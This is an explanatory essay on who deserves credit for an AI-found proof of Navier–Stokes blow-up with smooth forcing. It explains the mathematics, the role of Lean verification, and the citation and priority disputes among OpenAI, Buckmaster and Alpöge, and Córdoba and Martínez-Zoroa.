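# Who deserves credit for the AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof

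## The Navier–Stokes proof and the kinds of credit at stake

On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard mathematical description of moving fluids, can break down, with a fluid that starts at rest reaching unlimited speed within a finite time. The proof settles one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered a million dollars each in 2000. About 10,000 AI agents found it, each a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps and can exchange messages with other copies. A computer has checked every step of the argument, so the dispute that followed has been mainly about who deserves credit. The candidates are the model, the OpenAI staff who ran it, two mathematicians who had just proved closely related results with AI help, and two Spanish mathematicians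 whose earlier ideas both groups used.

### The equations and Clay's question

The equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to each small parcel of a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  div u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any external force, such as gravity. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid cannot be squeezed into a smaller volume. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

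Engineers solve these equations numerically every day, for aircraft, weather and blood flow. As Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news*, the task was to prove a general property of the solutions. Clay wanted a proof about smoothness, not a better numerical method. A smooth flow has derivatives of every order, and so no jumps, corners or spikes. Smoothness could fail because of the term (u·∇)u, through which the fluid carries its own velocity along and can concentrate it. Viscosity counteracts this by evening out differences in speed. In two dimensions, viscosity is always enough to keep the flow smooth, as Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in the middle of the last century. In three dimensions, a spinning column of fluid can also stretch and so spin faster, and Gómez-Serrano (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, names this stretching as one of the main suspected causes of any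 breakdown.

Mathematicians have long known that a smooth three-dimensional flow stays smooth for at least a short time. If it stops being smooth, it "blows up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Real fluids don't do this because they consist of molecules, while the equations treat them as continuous. Blow-up is a failure of the model and has no immediate practical consequences. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions in a generalised, possibly rough sense exist for all time, but whether they stay smooth remained open for some ninety years.

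Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem, which the institute now distributes as *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). A solver had to prove any one of four statements, all about three dimensions and positive viscosity:

- (A) With no external force, every smooth starting flow in unlimited space (one that dies away at great distances) has a solution that stays smooth, with bounded energy, for all time.
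- (B) With no external force, the same holds for flows that repeat periodically in space.
- (C) In unlimited space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time.
- (D) There is such a breakdown for periodic flows.

Statements (A) and (B) rule out a force, while (C) and (D) allow one. Fefferman explains the choice of four statements as giving solvers "reasonable leeway" while "retaining the heart of the problem", and the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules provide for a resolution in either direction. But (A) and (C) could both be true, because fluids might always stay smooth without a force and sometimes break down with one. OpenAI proved (C) and (D), which answers the question as Clay posed it but leaves undecided whether a viscous fluid can blow up without a force. Proving that it can would have been a stronger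 result, since (C) allows the force to be zero.

### Why a smooth force is allowed

It is fair to suspect that the speed becomes infinite only because the force pushes the fluid hard enough. With a rough force, that suspicion is justified. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI's manuscript of the proof, describes how one can take any incompressible flow, including one whose speed becomes infinite, calculate by how much it fails to satisfy the equations without a force, and use that mismatch as the force. The flow then satisfies the equations with the force by construction. Ordinarily, though, the mismatch becomes infinite at the same moment as the speed, so whoever chose the force has built the infinity into it.

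Fefferman's conditions rule out this approach. The force must have derivatives of every order, including at and after the moment of blow-up, and all of them must decay quickly at large distances and late times. Acceleration, pressure and friction may each grow without limit as the blow-up approaches, but they must cancel so exactly that the force left over is still smooth. If they do, the fluid's own motion has produced the infinite speed.

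OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. If τ is the time left before blow-up, the radius of the vortex's core shrinks like τ^(1/2), its height shrinks like τ^(1/2−h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100, and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2−h). The core's energy scales as volume times speed squared, which is τ^(3/2−h) × τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h), so it falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite. Most of the difficulty is in a ring around the core, where the balance fails and the required force would become infinite. The proof fixes this by adding trains of small oscillating pulses whose momentum cancels the infinite part.

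### What OpenAI published, and what Lean certifies

OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), came with the roughly 165-page manuscript and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The main theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed while its energy stays bounded. The code collection *NavierStokesAndEuler* contains Lean proofs of statements (C) and (D). It also contains a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up without any force, which is the subject of a companion manuscript, *Finite Time Blowup for the Euler Equation*.

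Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013, as a tool for proving computer code correct. An author, human or machine, writes out the definitions, the theorem and each inference, and Lean rejects any inference that does not follow. Passing this check "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct, Joseph Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that humans must still confirm that the theorem written in Lean means the same as the one mathematicians had in mind. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a Lean proof was more likely to fail because the problem statement was coded wrongly than because Lean itself had a bug. For Navier–Stokes, checking the statement means comparing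 a few definitions and two statements with Fefferman's text, which is much less work than refereeing 165 pages.

Passing a Lean check doesn't establish where the ideas came from, who had them first, whether the manuscript cites the right people, or whether anyone understands the argument. In his Computational Complexity post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed that mathematicians on both sides of the Navier–Stokes affair were using Lean to time-stamp theorems they had not yet written up readably. A group can now claim a theorem before explaining it to anyone, and possibly before anyone in the group could explain it.

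### The people

OpenAI's manuscript lists the company as its author and names no individual. The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck answered for the work at the press briefing.

Tristan Buckmaster is a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster released several results that the two had obtained with help from various AI models, including OpenAI's. The main result was a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI acknowledges that it began its own effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about this work, but denies having seen any of the work before Buckmaster released it.

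Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, of CUNEF University, had spent several years constructing blow-ups with a force. Their forces were too rough to meet Clay's conditions. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted groups relied heavily on their strategy.

Silvia De Toffoli, of the University School for Advanced Studies IUSS Pavia, and Eamon Duede, of Princeton and Purdue, are philosophers who had no part in the mathematics. Four days after the announcement, they published the essay *After Math* (2026) on the blog of the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao. The essay distinguishes a logical proof, whose validity a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, whose ideas mathematicians can grasp, share and reuse. They argue that a real solution needs both, and that OpenAI had so far supplied only an answer.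 If they are right, part of the credit for solving the problem is still unclaimed.

### Five things that go by the name of credit

People who disagree about who "deserves credit" for the proof are often answering different questions. The most formal question is who counts as an author. An author is named as a maker of the work and is also responsible for its content. If a step fails or a source is missing, the author has a duty to correct it.

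Priority belongs to whoever reached a result first. Deciding it requires comparing the dates and the exact statements of the theorems. Blow-up of the Euler equations with a force and blow-up without one are different theorems, so two groups can each be first to prove one of them.

Acknowledgement is the credit an author owes to the people whose ideas the work uses, normally given as a citation. It takes nothing away from authorship or priority, so it is the easiest kind of credit to give and the hardest to excuse leaving out. Deciding whom to acknowledge requires knowing the work's provenance, the record of where its ideas came from, and that record may be hard to read for a proof by thousands of agents.

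Praise is a looser kind of credit. People give it when they judge that somebody did something difficult, original or fruitful, so a person can earn it without having proved the final theorem, and an author can earn little of it if most of the achievement came from elsewhere. Finally, institutions award prizes under their own rules. A prize may be for a single theorem, like Clay's, or for a young mathematician's body of work, like the Fields Medal.

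Within days, different kinds of credit for the Navier–Stokes proof had gone to different parties, and all of these attributions can be right at once. OpenAI was the author. The first version of its manuscript had sixteen references, none of them to Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Público's *OpenAI rectifica y cita las contribuciones de dos matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company had amended the manuscript by 10 September to cite both. Diario de León's *Los matemáticos españoles celebran el reconocimiento de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the two welcomed the recognition and said they and the company had not been in contact. They therefore had acknowledgement but no share in the authorship. Fefferman also called them the heroes of the story. OpenAI claimed priority for Navier–Stokes and recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for the Euler equations with a force. It said it did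 not intend to claim Clay's million-dollar prize, and Buckmaster thought Martínez-Zoroa should have a Fields Medal.

### Why mathematicians care

Mathematicians rarely earn money directly from their theorems, but universities hire and promote them largely on the results that carry their names. Someone who isn't credited can miss out on a job, and this hurts people early in their careers most. The link between credit and careers also gives the profession some leverage. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, complains that papers OpenAI released in October violate the community's expectations of attribution, and advises mathematicians to focus on hiring, publishing and training students, over which they have far more control than over the conduct of very large companies.

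Readers also draw conclusions from citations. In May 2026, after an earlier OpenAI proof did not cite closely related work, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood remarked that if a human author had done this, colleagues would assume that the author did not know the work and had found the ideas independently. A comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes the passage. The assumption is reasonable only because professional norms oblige mathematicians to cite what they know. It is much less reliable for a model that has absorbed a large part of the literature in training. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises a more immediate question of trust, which is whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used such tools on unpublished discoveries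 of their own.

Credit also influences what people work on. Clay created its prizes partly to emphasise the importance of working on "the deepest, most difficult problems", according to the description of the Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, and Tao, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, calls such questions "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of scientists. But credit can misdirect effort. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, starts from the common view among mathematicians that the profession rewarded new proofs because they were a good proxy for human understanding, and that the proxy loses value once machines can produce proofs without it. Sanderson wants academic credit to go to good explanations as well.

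Tao himself worried about secrecy. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem could now set off a massive AI effort to solve it, and that incentives might be turning against sharing promising directions at all. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method while the last step was still missing. If they had withheld it until they could finish the proof, neither AI-assisted group could have built on it.

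## The earlier mathematics the proof builds on

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method is the closest published precursor to both AI-assisted results. It is less clear than the first press reports suggested how much of the method OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses. OpenAI's separate proof for the Euler equations resembles the method more closely.

### From Leray to Tao

Besides his generalised solutions, Leray described a form that a blow-up might take, a self-similar flow, which keeps its shape while it shrinks and speeds up. If τ is the time left before the blow-up, the flow's size falls like τ^(1/2) and its speed rises like τ^(−1/2). *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), a more readable version of OpenAI's construction of the vortex, lists the theorems that limit this idea. Nečas, Růžička and Šverák proved that, without a force, no such flow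 exists if the cube of its speed has a finite total over all space. Tsai proved a similar result under a condition on the energy. These theorems don't apply to OpenAI's vortex because a force acts on it, and because its height shrinks more slowly than its radius.

Tao (2014) replaced the term (u·∇)u with an averaged version that, like the original, neither creates nor destroys energy. The averaged equation has smooth solutions that blow up. A proof that real flows stay smooth therefore can't rely only on the energy balance and general estimates of that term's size, because the same proof would apply to the averaged equation, where the conclusion is false. Tao also proposed a programme for extending the blow-up to the true equations. The paper, published in a journal in 2016, made a blow-up more plausible. OpenAI's manuscript cites it in its historical survey but builds its vortex by a different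 method.

In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated a frictionless fluid in a cylinder and found what looked like a blow-up, and similar computer-assisted work came to dominate the search for one. But in a February 2026 preprint, Vlad Vicol of New York University and his coauthors showed that practically any Euler blow-up with symmetry about an axis would disappear once friction was added back, according to Scientific American's *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*. Vicol concluded that a Navier–Stokes blow-up would have to come from "some kind of interplay" between viscosity and flow.

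### Building a blow-up in layers

Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral thesis, which Córdoba supervised, used an approach that didn't require a computer. Quanta Magazine describes the pair as oddballs in their field.

In simplified form, their method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple of very short wavelength near one point. The flow stretches the ripple and makes it grow, until the velocity changes more steeply across the ripple than anywhere in the original flow. They then add a much finer ripple to the combined flow, and so on. Each new ripple grows faster than the last because the flow amplifying it is steeper. If each stage makes the flow ten times steeper and so takes a tenth as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …, which is finite, and by the end the steepness is infinite. Martínez-Zoroa calls this an "infinite cascade".

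Ripples grow for different reasons in different equations. The Boussinesq equations describe a fluid that rises or sinks according to its temperature. *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, by Alpöge and Buckmaster, starts with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid. A parcel that drifts upwards is then warmer than the fluid around it, so it rises further. This instability amplifies every layer.

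The force makes the construction manageable. Each layer of ripples disturbs the earlier ones, and a solution without a force would have to account for all of those disturbances exactly. With a force, the mathematician can define the flow as the sum of the layers and set the force equal to whatever remains when that flow is put into the equations.

Using a rough force to produce a blow-up can look like cheating. Zhang (2024), who built a forced Navier–Stokes blow-up in a finite cylinder, conceded that one could call such a result "not too surprising".

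### Why the force was rough

In *Blow-up for the incompressible 3D-Euler equations* (2023), Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained a blow-up with a force of class C^(1,1/2−ε), where ε is any small positive number. Such a force has first derivatives, which differ by at most a constant times d^(1/2−ε) between points a small distance d apart. It need not have second derivatives, so it falls far short of Clay's conditions. Córdoba and two co-authors (2025) proved a similar theorem for the Boussinesq equations that allows a rougher force, with an exponent of about 0.15 in place of 1/2.

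The roughness comes from mismatches that shrink too slowly as the ripples get finer. Suppose the nth ripple has frequency N and leaves a mismatch of size N^(−s) for the force to absorb. Each differentiation multiplies a ripple's size by about N, so the kth derivative of the mismatch has size N^(k−s). As N goes to infinity, these derivatives shrink to zero if k is less than s and grow without limit if k is greater. The 2023 force behaves as though s were just under 3/2. For the force to be smooth, the mismatches must shrink faster than N^(−s) for every s.

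The remedy is to correct each layer repeatedly, each time calculating the remaining mismatch and adding a smaller ripple that cancels most of it. Finer layers get more rounds of correction, so s grows from layer to layer and every derivative of the total force stays finite.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already done this for the incompressible porous media equation, which describes fluid seeping through a material such as sand. OpenAI's companion manuscript on the Euler equations credits their paper with using approximations of increasing order, which keep every spatial derivative of the force bounded. Quanta Magazine's account therefore understates their work when it describes smoothing the force as the hurdle that remained for the AI groups. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's bounds covered variation in space, but a smooth force must also vary smoothly in time. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu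 achieved smoothness in time for periodic flows in *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing*, "by adapting the techniques" of the earlier paper. Alpöge and Buckmaster then went on to the Boussinesq and Euler equations.

Viscosity remained an obstacle. It damps a ripple of frequency N at a rate proportional to N², so it damps the finest layers of a cascade most strongly. Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng proved blow-up for "hypodissipative" Navier–Stokes equations, in which the damping grows only like a small power of N. Lei and Ren note that the force in that theorem belongs to a class for which the equations are well behaved for at least a short time, which partly answers the charge of cheating. But the programme had not yet published a proof of blow-up with both a smooth force and full viscosity.

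*Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), a note signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", summarises Buckmaster's emphatic statement that neither he and Alpöge nor a language model invented the programme, and that its foundational ideas belong to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster's case for giving Martínez-Zoroa a Fields Medal also rests on "this body of work", so it doesn't depend on who proved the last theorem. His testimony deserves weight because he was giving away credit he might have tried to keep. But it also helped him against OpenAI, since the more of the strategy the two Spaniards had supplied, the less OpenAI could claim to have found by itself.

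### What OpenAI's proof adds

In their second paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, Lei and Ren compare OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the cascades. A cascade reaches infinity by adding ever finer layers. In OpenAI's proof, the speed instead becomes infinite in a single collapsing vortex, and the oscillating pulses supply momentum missing from the ring around the vortex's core.

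A pulse can transport angular momentum even though its velocity averages to zero around the ring. Suppose the fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than average and the fluid moving inwards slightly slower. Both then shift angular momentum outwards, so the transport doesn't cancel. Doubling a pulse's strength quadruples the transport, and reversing the pulse leaves it unchanged. Two families of pulses can therefore produce only positive combinations of their individual transports, so the vortex needs a shape whose missing momentum lies within that range. Constructing such a vortex takes up nearly half of the manuscript's pages.

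The pulses also have to grow despite friction. The vortex turns at a rate of about τ^(−1−h), which is its speed τ^(−1/2−h) divided by its radius τ^(1/2). The proof gives the pulses a frequency of about τ^(−(1+h)/2). Friction damps them at a rate proportional to the square of their frequency, which is again about τ^(−1−h), so growth and damping are comparable. The pulses start at an angle that lets the vortex amplify them. As the vortex winds them tighter, their wavelength shortens until friction outweighs the amplification. Each pulse swells and then fades almost to nothing, so switching it on and off adds very little to the force. Friction also matters at leading order in the core, which fits Vicol's expectation of an interplay.

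Several of these parts build on earlier work, which OpenAI's manuscript cites. Lifschitz and Hameiri, and independently Friedlander and Vishik, worked out in 1991 how a background flow carries and amplifies short waves. Daneri and Székelyhidi used oscillations to produce a prescribed average transport of momentum, as part of convex integration, a technique that builds solutions of fluid equations by adding faster and faster oscillations. Lei and Ren point out that OpenAI's pulses differ because they must also obey the dynamics of the vortex they travel through. The new achievement is a vortex and pulses that fit each other, together with a scheme of corrections that leaves a smooth force.

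The proof still shares a good deal with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme. Both treat the force as whatever the equations leave over, use the existing flow to amplify fine oscillations, and correct repeatedly until the remainder is smaller than every power of the relevant scale. But a solver could have found each of these ideas elsewhere. Clay's statement (C) allows a force, and the amplification of short waves was in the literature by 1991. The resemblance alone therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI's agents took the ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

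The resemblance is much closer in the Euler proof, which uses a cascade: at each stage, a "parent" flow amplifies a small, localised oscillation, and the result becomes the parent for the next stage. OpenAI's advance was to make this work without a force. Each stage solves the equations exactly, and the initial ripples are so small that together they form a smooth starting flow. In an October version of its manuscript, OpenAI remarks that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa "also" had one layer of spinning fluid amplify a smaller one, which acknowledges a similarity but not a debt. OpenAI says it then prompted the Navier–Stokes agents with the Euler solution, so a cascade was part of the input to their search, even though the final proof doesn't rely on one.

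Early reports described the link in stronger terms. Howlett wrote that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach the AI used, and that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. OpenAI said the proofs "differ significantly". Both descriptions are defensible, since the general strategy is similar but the mechanism is different. Lei and Ren are more reliable on the mechanism because they worked through the proof over several weeks, while the press reports appeared on the day of its release.

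On the eve of OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, on his blog What's new, that after Alpöge and Buckmaster's breakthrough a Navier–Stokes blow-up looked "very feasible" in the near future, and that it should even be possible without a force. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of posts from those days, adds that he saw no obstacle in principle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes, but had little interest in seeing someone use enormous computing power to do it. OpenAI's proof took a different path. If it had only extended the method that way, most of the praise for ideas would belong to the earlier authors. Lei and Ren, who claim no original contribution of their own, call the proof "a major advance". Scientific American was less hopeful than Tao about removing the force, because the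 method depends on it so heavily.

### What OpenAI cited

The sixteen references in the first version of the Navier–Stokes manuscript include the founding papers of Euler, Navier and Stokes, Fefferman's problem statement and a textbook on singular integrals. The rest cover Leray and later regularity theory, Tao's averaged equation, convex integration and the physics of waves in shearing flows. They include a 2019 paper by Buckmaster and Vicol. One reference, by Albritton, Brué and Colombo, concerns the forced equations, but it shows that a single force can produce two different solutions. None of the references proves blow-up with a force. The announcement names Navier, Stokes and Leray as predecessors and discusses Alpöge and Buckmaster under "Concurrent work", but it does not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

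A specialist would have noticed the gap at once, because a reader of a theorem about forced blow-up needs to know which forced blow-ups came before it. A similar complaint had come earlier, in August 2026, when Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objected that an OpenAI result on sphere packing relied on his 2016 paper. eChai Ventures quotes him as saying the company was "running roughshod over the work of others who came before them".

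### What is owed to published work

Adding the missing references dealt with the immediate complaint. Some would say a company owes more to the literature its model learned from, since universities and public funders paid for most of it and the company can turn it into a commercial advantage. Mathematicians may also lose the chance to develop their own ideas. Someone who publishes a promising method can usually count on a few years to develop it, alone or with students, but OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves", Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine. The Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, quoted by eChai Ventures, fears that AI discoveries could end whole fields "before they have had time to develop to their full potential".

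The reply is that every mathematician learns from other people's papers, often at public expense, and credits them with a citation. Authors publish theorems so that others can use them. Alpöge and Buckmaster openly did what OpenAI is accused of doing. Their paper with Coiculescu explains that they used Claude, Anthropic's model, to pick out the key elements of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's porous-media proof and reproduce the argument. Claude's first version followed the structure of the original quite closely, and they then simplified it with ideas of their own. They named Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the title. Martínez-Zoroa said he was very happy for Buckmaster, and it would be odd to say Buckmaster owed anything more.

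The analogy with a human reader holds for the use of published ideas. Using a machine to build on a theorem doesn't make the theorem its author's property. The argument from training is also too broad. If training on a paper creates a special debt, OpenAI owes it to everyone who wrote a textbook or lecture note in the training data, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have no better claim than thousands of others. They stand out because their mathematics is so close to the new results, and a citation records that closeness. A debt to the literature as a whole may still exist, but a company would have to meet it by benefiting mathematics in general, for instance by publishing its proofs openly, as OpenAI did here.

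The analogy is weaker when it comes to tracing sources. A mathematician can usually remember reading a paper, and colleagues can ask, but a model may have absorbed a method in training without leaving any record its owner can consult. Even an honest owner might not know whether the model had drawn on earlier work. But authors also cite to show readers how a result relates to earlier work, and OpenAI would have had that duty even if its agents had reinvented everything. A company that can't trace its model's sources therefore has to search the literature more carefully than a human author would, and OpenAI had agents that could read a stored copy of the internet.

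The two cases also differ in speed, although the harm this causes isn't really a matter of credit owed for past help. Authors lose an opportunity when a company takes their next step within days, whether or not the model ever read their work. Better citation can't repair that. The profession would need a separate rule about when companies may pursue a programme that others are still developing, and it would have to apply equally to a rich university with the same computers.

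The case therefore supports citing Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prominently and stating plainly which ideas the proofs share with theirs, but not naming them as authors of an argument they didn't write. Evidence that the agents worked directly from their papers would strengthen their claim. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI could search these for the two surnames. That would show whether the agents discussed the papers by name, but not what the model had already learned in training.

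## Priority between OpenAI and Buckmaster and Alpöge

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's claim to credit rests on publicly available papers. Buckmaster and Alpöge, however, had not published their results when OpenAI launched its agents because of a rumour about those results. The two sides broadly agree on the dates but disagree about what people said in private on 6 September.

### The dates

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked together for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Boussinesq and Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first machine-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", according to Quanta Magazine. By 22 August they had checked it in Lean, and they then began to work through it and turn it into a readable paper.

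OpenAI began training its new internal model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. The agents that solved the unforced Euler problem took about 50 hours, so OpenAI can't have had that result before 3 September. It had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September and finished checking it in Lean on 6 September.

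On 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. By his account, he had heard that Anthropic had supposedly solved a major problem, guessed that the story was about him, and wanted to explain that the collaboration was private and its results would appear soon. The mathematician answered the same day, asking for details so that the two sides could avoid competing, and offering computing power. OpenAI's agents had already been running for about two days. The mathematician did not mention them in the reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, but may not have known about them.

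According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster's release came just before midnight on Monday 7 September and OpenAI's came twelve hours later, though some accounts date both to 8 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted more time to write. Buckmaster said that a leak had forced them to hurry, and apologised that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop".

### Which theorem each side proved

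| Who | Equation | Force | State on 8 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Porous media, 2D | Smooth | Paper public; checked in Lean, files to follow |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Boussinesq, 2D | Smooth | Paper and Lean proof public |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler, 3D | Smooth | Paper and Lean proof public |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes with weakened friction | Not stated | Announced only; Lean check unfinished |
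| OpenAI | Euler, 3D | None | Manuscript and Lean proof public |
| OpenAI | Navier–Stokes, 3D, full friction | Smooth | Manuscript and Lean proof public |

A force of zero is smooth, so OpenAI's Euler theorem implies that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth force, which is the main result Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved. If OpenAI had found its proof in July, it would have had priority for both results. But the pair had their proof at least 19 days before OpenAI had its own, and they also published first, so OpenAI was right to recognise their priority. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* also describes the flow as symmetric about an axis, so the pair's theorem has content of its own.

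OpenAI has clear priority on Navier–Stokes, where Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unfinished result for an easier version of the equations. Neither Euler theorem settles Navier–Stokes, because viscosity might prevent the blow-up. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem doesn't settle Euler either, because it covers every positive viscosity but not zero.

Anima Anandkumar of Caltech also claimed a singularity for Euler without a force. According to eChai Ventures, she announced it within three hours of Buckmaster's release, before OpenAI. Anandkumar and two colleagues had used a neural network to compute an approximate solution, which they hoped to turn into a proof by showing that it was stable. Tao noted that they still lacked a rigorous proof of stability. Mathematicians give priority for a proof, so the earlier announcement doesn't take priority over OpenAI's theorem.

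Buckmaster and Alpöge have since gone further. In November, *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, 2026) proved an Euler blow-up without a force. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) lists a manuscript by Alpöge and Buckmaster, dated 20 November, on blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations. That is more than ten weeks after OpenAI published, but the gap doesn't show how long the pair would have needed on their own, because by then they could read OpenAI's proof.

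Buckmaster and Alpöge may have been further along in September than their published papers suggest. When Alpöge began reading OpenAI's proof on 8 September, he wrote that it looked more like "another euler blowup proof we had", whose ingredients had inspired the pun "smooth criminale". The November paper builds its flow from Craik–Criminale waves, which are exact wave solutions in a stretching flow, described by Alex Craik and William Criminale in 1986. But on the night of 7 September, Buckmaster had said only that the pair could see a possible path to unforced Euler. Unpublished work rarely earns priority because nobody else can check what it contained.

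The November paper has 55 references but doesn't cite OpenAI's Euler manuscript, which had been public for about two months and also proves blow-up without a force. Mathematicians rightly criticised OpenAI for leaving out the closest earlier work. By the same standard, the November paper should have cited the Euler manuscript, even though the two sides had fallen out.

### The conversations of 6 September

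OpenAI's first approach was a text message from Bubeck to Alpöge. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck later confirmed the screenshot in circulation. He wrote that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input", offered to share everything, including the prompts, and added, "All the academic accolades for this historic result goes to you and Tristan". OpenAI says the rumour had led it to believe that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI believed that, the offer was generous, because it accepted their priority before anyone at OpenAI had seen a proof from them.

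Buckmaster then spoke to Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician twice that afternoon. Alpöge was on neither call. Bubeck says Alpöge refused repeated requests to join, while Buckmaster says Alpöge wanted the conversations to go through him. Bubeck says he was surprised to learn on one of the calls that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. The reason for offering them priority on Navier–Stokes no longer applied.

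Buckmaster says OpenAI made him two proposals. Under one, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post the Navier–Stokes result the next day. Under the other, Buckmaster alone would write a paper presenting the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledging that an OpenAI model had found it. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent [Alpöge] removed from authorship". Buckmaster declined both proposals.

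According to Bubeck, the two sides were brainstorming, and one idea was for Buckmaster to be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck says he then commented that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee", because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge as an author of Alpöge's own work.

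Bubeck's and Buckmaster's accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Bubeck denies trying to take Alpöge off the Euler papers, but the proposal Buckmaster describes concerned a paper on Navier–Stokes. In both accounts, Bubeck was willing to put Buckmaster's name on that paper and reluctant to add Alpöge's. Neither mathematician had contributed to the proof, so by ordinary standards neither belonged on the paper, and omitting Alpöge would not have denied him earned credit. But the proposal treated two equal collaborators differently because of who employed one of them. Bubeck says he also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, and did not know how to give a rival's employee access to it. That was a commercial reason rather than an academic one, and Buckmaster had no duty to accept it.

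Alpöge later wrote that he had heard the loud conversation from the hallway, including a part "where a millennium prize was offered" if he came off the paper. OpenAI could not award the prize itself, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirms that the company offered to suggest the pair for it, let them publish first and make Buckmaster lead author. He does not mention a condition that Alpöge leave the paper, and nobody else has confirmed Alpöge's version.

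The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's part in the work. Buckmaster described the collaboration as purely personal. Bubeck says that the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, and that he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. In the November paper, Alpöge and colleagues thank Anthropic "for supporting the collaboration from which this paper grew". This is some evidence for Bubeck's suspicion, but they don't say what the support was or when it began, and it may have come after September. Anthropic's involvement makes no difference to priority, because the people who proved the forced Euler theorem first did so whether or not an employer helped with the tools.

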